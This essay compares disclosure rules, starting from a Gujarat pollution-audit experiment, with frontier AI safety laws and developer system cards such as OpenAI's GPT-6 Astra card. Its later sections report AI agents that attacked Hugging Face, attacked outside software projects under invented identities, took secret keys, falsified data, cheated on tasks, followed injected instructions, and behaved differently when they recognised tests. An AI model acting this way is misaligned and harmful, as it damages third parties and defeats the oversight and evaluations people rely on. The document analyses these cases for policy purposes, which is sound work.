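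The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above it. The regulator punished such plants much more harshly than those slightly over the limit. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were the harshest ones, a warning of closure or an order to cut off the electricity. For plants at more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. Accurate reports therefore gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to spend money on cleaning up.

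These audit reports went to a regulator with the power and willingness to punish plants. Without that, more accurate reports would probably have changed little. The experiment also did little to get more plants to file, and about three in ten did not submit an audit in either year, with or without the changes. Some were exempt or had closed, but others risked the penalty. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to file.

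Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. The cost figure includes equipment for cutting pollution but not other clean-up costs. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might have found ways to bribe the engineering colleges too.

### Designing an independent audit

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but two non-randomised comparisons offer some evidence. At the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, the pollution they reported at assigned plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors whose reading at one plant under the old system had recently been repeated also became more accurate at other plants under that system. Both comparisons suggest that auditors respond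 to the chance that someone will check their work.

The changes probably support one another. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat readings give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If a central body assigns auditors but pays too little, they will skip the sampling. If it pays well but nobody checks the results, an auditor can keep the fee and also take a bribe for a favourable report. The Gujarat court's original safeguards, such as rotating auditors and threatening to strike them off, were not enough while plants hired their own auditors.

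In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They expected the details of a reform would have to vary between markets. Measuring the pollution in a factory's wastewater takes about a day, so a new auditor can start at once. A financial auditor must first learn a company's books, so it may make sense to assign that auditor for several years instead of one. Large audit firms with valuable reputations may also have stronger reasons to be honest, though they have not always been honest.

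Pollution is also unusually easy to audit. A second team can sample the same pipe a few days later with the same equipment, and the regulator can pay the first auditor according to how well the two numbers agree. If two auditors disagreed about something with no standard measurement, such as whether a company's safety procedures are adequate, their disagreement would not show which was wrong. A regulator could still assign the auditor and pay from a central fund, but rewarding accuracy would be harder.

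## What the law makes frontier AI developers disclose

Most of the new laws on frontier AI require developers to describe their safety procedures. Outsiders can't measure these procedures in a day, as they can the pollution in a pipe. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The table also includes a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House.

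| Source of the duty | What the developer discloses | Who sees it | Outside checking | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework | Public | None required | $1 million per violation |
| California | Transparency report on each released model | Public | None required, but the report must say how far outside evaluators were involved | $1 million per violation |
| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | State agencies | Emergency office reviews reports | $1 million per violation |
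| California | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Emergency office, in confidence | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Framework and transparency report, much as in California | Public | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York | Ownership statement; incidents within 72 hours | Financial regulator | Regulator may add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
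| Illinois | Framework and transparency report, much as in California | Public | Yearly independent audit from 2028, with a redacted report for the public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Emergency agency and attorney general | Agencies receive reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | AI Office can evaluate the model | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
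| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Public | AI Office | Same |
| EU code of practice | Framework, full risk report on each model, serious incidents | AI Office; the public may get summaries | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | None for breaking the code itself |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | – | Auditor, voluntarily | None |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers every developer above the computing threshold and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue over $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk and the theft of unreleased models. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The law counts only incidents in which a model gives expert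 help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure, because a large developer must also follow its own framework and can be fined for breaking it. But the company writes that framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

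A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. An existing system card can serve as the report. The legislature wrote in the act that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it let each company choose its own tests and thresholds. Readers may therefore be unable to compare two models even if both reports comply with the law. A company can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

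A developer does not have to publish a report on a model until outsiders can use it. A large developer must, however, send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the name suggests. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack counts if it does harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the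 deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI asked for changes to the law in August. The company wanted it to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

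The law also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified.

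Only the attorney general can seek the fine of up to $1 million, and only from a large developer. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the act sets no fine for violating them.

### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, moved closer to California's law but gave more power to a regulator. Large developers must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. They must renew the statement every two years and pay fees that fund the office in charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Developers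 must also report incidents within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. When the governor signed the original bill in December 2025, her office put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An early version of the New York bill required outside auditors, but lawmakers removed the requirement. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits for frontier AI. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The company then publishes a redacted audit report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

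Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that the process works, which may be too generous. The audit tests compliance with a law that lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, as plants in Gujarat did when auditors reported false readings.

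Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, address who may audit AI. As first drafted, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, with certified developers gaining some protection from lawsuits. Neither draft required developers to commission an audit.

### What the EU's AI Office sees

Under the EU's AI Act, much more of the information stays between the developer and the regulator. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and must publish a summary of the data it trained the model on. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations,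 a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the law still applies to companies that decline, as Meta did. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, covering the tests, the results and the reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive material. Signatories also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

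Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, even if nobody is hurt. The fines are also larger. A developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €300 million for breaking the act.

### The White House accord and federal law

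On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quoted descriptions of it as a "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". Forbes reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, no agency can fine a company that ignores it, and the public has no right to see what the auditor finds.

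Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026, and no federal statute had overridden the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order does not itself cancel any of them.

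The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a federal minimum more likely than a ban on state rules, though Trump could still veto it.

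Federal pressure has already affected at least one state. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Enforcement so far

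California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to news reports, he alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing was a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could also violate that law.

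SB 53 provides only for a fine, while the older laws also offer other remedies. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*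 reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Private groups can't enforce SB 53, because it gives only whistleblowers a right to sue. Four nonprofits therefore relied on the Unfair Competition Law when they sued five developers, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

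### Evidence for the next law

SB 53 grew out of the report that California's governor requested in 2024 after vetoing a stricter bill. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies use their own expertise to manage risks and publish information about them, while outsiders check the claims. Because the science of testing AI models was still immature, they also recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the facts needed to write better rules later.

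*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence now. The report is well informed, but it is not a neutral assessment of the law. Some of its writers also worked on the 2025 report, and one contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.

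Given this aim, a transparency report needs a different test from a nutrition label or a loan form. A reasonable one is whether officials learn facts they would not otherwise have had, soon enough to act on them. A report can succeed even if no customer reads it, provided that a legislator or regulator learns something from it that changes the next decision. A report that customers find clear can still fail if it leaves out incidents that would have shown a need for stricter rules.

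The incident rules do poorly by that standard. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the first summary reports no incidents, legislators could not tell whether the models were safe, companies failed to report, or events like the Hugging Face attack did not meet the definition. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

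The rules also need a way to change in response to evidence. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but the legislature has to make the change. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements itself, so it would not need a new law to respond to a gap like the one the Hugging Face attack exposed.

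## What AI developers' safety reports have contained

On 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. The report is worth examining closely because OpenAI had a lot to explain. Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

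The card and its appendices contain nearly 250,000 characters, or about 40,000 words, which would take more than two hours to read at 300 words a minute. Anthropic's report for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), and its report for Claude Opus 4.7 had 232, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

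A long report can still give little detail on important subjects. OpenAI wrote that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, which could describe almost any model. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, including data acquisition, safety practices, testing before release and effects after release. The Astra card provides much more information about testing than about data, although EU law requires a separate public summary of training data.

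### Measurements and judgements

The table gives examples of OpenAI's claims about Astra, which include both measurements and the company's own decisions about what the measurements mean. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models.

| Claim | Kind | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | Measurement | Irregular, the security company that ran the test |
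| Astra received 34 serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 | Measurement, scored by another AI model | OpenAI, because the tasks came from its own staff |
| Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity | Judgement | Outsiders in part, because OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into |
| The safeguards are sufficient for release | Judgement | OpenAI, because its full safeguards report is private |

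A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

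Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved far more of Irregular's challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on tests that OpenAI ran itself. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its product, though the rating also advertises the model's capabilities. OpenAI reasonably withheld the product names because the flaws may not have been fixed yet, but this means readers can't check the findings for now.

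The biology ratings show how much judgement goes into choosing a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra "High", meaning that it may give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then used four tests to see whether Astra was "Critical", meaning that it could help an expert create a new threat. In one test, Astra had to predict the results of an unpublished laboratory experiment on how coronaviruses enter cells. It scored 0.42, and the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI wrote that setting the threshold was difficult and that it had relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored so far below the threshold that moving it slightly would not have changed the result. But nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.75 would be dangerous, or that one scoring 0.6 would not be.

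### How to count refusals and cheating

The method of counting can also decide a result. In another biology test, Astra answered 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold was 80%, the score of a group of experts. Astra got 63% right, which is below the threshold, but it had declined to answer about 27% of the questions because OpenAI trains it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. If it had left them out, the score would have been

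63.3 ÷ (100 − 26.7) = 86%.

OpenAI published both figures and chose the more cautious one. A reader who saw only the 63% figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though that figure was accurate.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into a bigger problem of this kind in June 2026 when it estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

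The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's reported success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under California's law, a developer could truthfully publish any of these figures.

Old tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of hacking tasks based on known flaws in browser software. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI also built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6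 Sol.

### What outside testers checked

Five outside organisations tested Astra, and OpenAI summarised their findings in its card. Besides Irregular, they were the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; SecureBio, which studies biological risks; and Gray Swan, which tests whether hidden instructions in web pages and documents can hijack a model. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed against Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

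These checks make the card more trustworthy, but some were brief. Apollo had three days, and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because its time was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being evaluated (in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest).

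AISI's results were the least favorable. It gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects unrelated to the exercise, though no real project was at risk. For example, it invented identities and made helpful contributions before submitting malicious code. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly.

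OpenAI's account of this test gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could not tell whether Astra was better or worse than the older model. AISI supplied a comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the release. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra, with some safeguards off, completed simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates differ from those in the card, so AISI may have used different settings or a stricter selection of tasks. Astra still did much worse than the older model on this measure, although OpenAI's release summary describes it as better aligned. That description could be right, because OpenAI's tests covered other kinds of misconduct, but the comparison would have helped anyone deciding in early September whether to trust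 the summary.

Ordinary readers can verify little in these reports on their own. Many of OpenAI's tests ran without the safeguards that customers get, so a customer who repeated them would get different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so its users cannot check what the model would do without the extra safeguards.

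### Models that can tell they are being tested

A safety test is less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had both models produce that step. One AI model simulated the software tools, and another looked for misconduct and graded its severity.

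Serious flags cover actions such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications and took a secret key from a running service so that it could read messages as that service. Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, although most other kinds of misconduct became less common.

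Astra's rate works out to about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. Even at that low rate, a company running a million such tasks a day would get more than 600 flags a day. OpenAI cautioned that its staff's work differs from its customers', so the rate among customers could be higher or lower.

Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is a reasonable check, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when its reasoning did not show it.

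Misconduct in tests matters less if a model misbehaves only when it correctly recognises a simulation. AISI raised this possibility about Astra's attacks on outside projects and was still running experiments on it when OpenAI published the card. But AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model that believes it is in a test can therefore still do real damage.

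### Summaries, revisions and references to other reports

Most people who hear about a safety report do so through a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the Astra card to seven points. It includes unwelcome news, such as the Critical rating and the finding that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable way to catch misconduct. It also repeats that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but leaves out how much more often Astra's reasoning mentioned a test. It also omits AISI's and Apollo's findings.

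Some intermediaries read beyond the summary. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, a trade press article from the week of the release, led with the problem of monitoring the model's reasoning and used wording that appears in the full card but not in the overview. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's report on an earlier model "stingy" compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Expert readers can therefore notice what a company has left out, at least when a competitor has disclosed more. These articles are some evidence that the reports have a professional audience, but they are too few to show how large it is.

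Early readers of the Astra card also saw a less cautious version. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that finding no failures in a test does not prove that the model will behave well in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. These revisions improved the card, and OpenAI listed them at the top, but a journalist who had written about the first version would have had to reopen the card to see them.

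Even a small edit to a safety report can change the scope of a commitment. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), one commitment had covered "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. On 10 February, Anthropic narrowed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that it was restoring the commitment's original wording. On the same day, at least four days after the card came out, it published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work.

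Some reports also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges the model's risk partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which is more capable overall and had already been assessed by the company as posing very low risk of misaligned behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise concludes that the model does not go beyond Anthropic's most capable one. This saves work and is reasonable if the comparison is sound. But readers who want the evidence have to find another report, and any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the later ones.

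In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the risk of misaligned behaviour was "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Without a number or a defined scale, readers can't tell how many such increases would still leave the risk "very low".

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A public framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the allegation could become the first test of the law.

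GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it, according to its tests and internal experts. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

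Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its compliance rests on a judgement. The company said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. The second point is stronger because it does not depend on how autonomous the model was. A rule does little to restrain a company if the company can decide what the rule means in the same document that reports its compliance.

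The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had already subpoenaed his group's communications, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said its similar subpoena to Encode was part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. The subpoenas are a reason not to treat either side as neutral, but none of this settles whether OpenAI broke the law.

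A company can also change its promises openly, as SB 53 allows. In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). To hold a developer to its framework, people therefore have to know which version applied when it released the model.

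### What the public learned about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of how much the public learns from developers. It took place on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI's finding.

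The Astra card followed a week later and gave much more information about the behaviour behind the attack. The agents had been trying to solve the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. For some of these problems, OpenAI therefore placed a second flag, as a decoy, in the surrounding computer systems, where the model had no permission to go. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

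OpenAI chose the problems to provoke cheating and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the 55.4% figure does not describe normal use. It does show that the older model, under pressure, had a strong tendency to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI built this test only after the attack, so no report published before July could have included the result.

A second test drew on how the agents had communicated with each other. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. Astra's results are encouraging, but they cover failures that OpenAI already knew about. The next failure may take a different form, as AISI's simulated attacks on outside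 software projects suggest.

Two days before the release, OpenAI also published *Path to Astra*, in which it described its work on the model's cybersecurity risks and promised to publish the details of its testing in the system card at launch, which it did. If California's lawsuit is right that OpenAI told investigators of far more incidents than it had disclosed publicly, the company may still know much more than its public reports contain.

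There was a longer delay at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Between late May and late July, Anthropic published safety reports on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. It may not have known about the breaches for much of that time, which would make the delay a failure of monitoring rather than candour, but the public still learned about them late.

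### What is missing about internal use

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test inside OpenAI, and a report on a released model is a poor source of information about such risks. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California requires summaries of the risk from internal use and the EU's code of practice asks how a developer has used a model. Neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must give, so a company could comply with very general statements.

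Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about the models that developers use for sensitive work, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety research. They would ask for answers every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They think four questions are the most useful for the least burden:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
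2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models?
3. Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains its main models does a human expert review, and how?

The Astra card covers some of this. OpenAI wrote that it had encrypted Astra's files, monitored all use of the model with software tools, and set up alerts to staff who could stop the model's work. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before its staff could use it widely. But the card's section on internal deployment gives no figure for human review. That figure matters because a mistake or act of sabotage in the training system could affect every later model. OpenAI also published the card only when it released Astra, after staff had been using the model.

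Companies have some good reasons for withholding such details, which could reveal research plans to competitors or show an attacker how to avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general summary and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outside testers. They also acknowledge a problem METR had raised, that a company required to publish whatever it finds may choose not to look too closely.

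They also concede that outsiders, who have no access to the models or the systems around them, cannot easily verify a report on internal use. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would leave a written record that regulators could use later. This is too optimistic if nobody is likely to discover the falsehood. Outside access is a better safeguard. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new weaknesses. METR has since published an assessment of internal risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models.

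## Which conditions for success hold for AI safety reports

Disclosure rules have had mixed results in other fields. Serious injuries fell at American mines after their owners had to report safety violations to investors, but restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles had no detectable effect on illness. The table compares the main cases with AI safety reports.

| Disclosure | Who used it | What it reported | Who could check it | What followed |
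|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | Almost nobody | Contract terms | Any buyer who read them | Too few readers to influence sellers |
| Large American companies' accounts | Professional investors | Sales, profits, insiders' dealings | Auditors and the SEC | Share prices rose about 3.5% as companies complied |
| Mortgage forms since 2015 | Borrowers | Interest rate and fees | Regulators | Loans became easier to compare, but rates did not fall lastingly |
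| Chile's food warnings | Shoppers | Sugar, calories, sodium and fat by weight | Any food laboratory | Sugar per dollar spent fell 9% |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Diners | Inspection result | County inspectors | Scores rose, with no detectable fall in illness |
| Medical consent forms | Patients, in part | Risks of treatment | Courts, after an injury | Many people misunderstood basic points |
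| Surgeons' death rates | Surgeons more than patients | Deaths after bypass surgery | State officials | Surgeons avoided sick patients, though weak hospitals later improved |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Investors and journalists | Pounds released | Nobody routinely | Reported releases fell 46%, for uncertain reasons |
| Mine safety records | Investors and executives | Violations and deaths | Federal inspectors | Serious injuries fell about 13% |
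| Fracking disclosures | Local campaigners | Wells and fluids | Anyone who tested nearby rivers | The effect on water fell by 9% to 17% |
| Gujarat audits after the reform | Pollution regulator | Pollutant readings | A second testing team | False passes fell by four-fifths, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up |
| AI safety reports | Researchers, journalists, some officials | Test results and company judgements | Outside testers, in part | Too early to measure |

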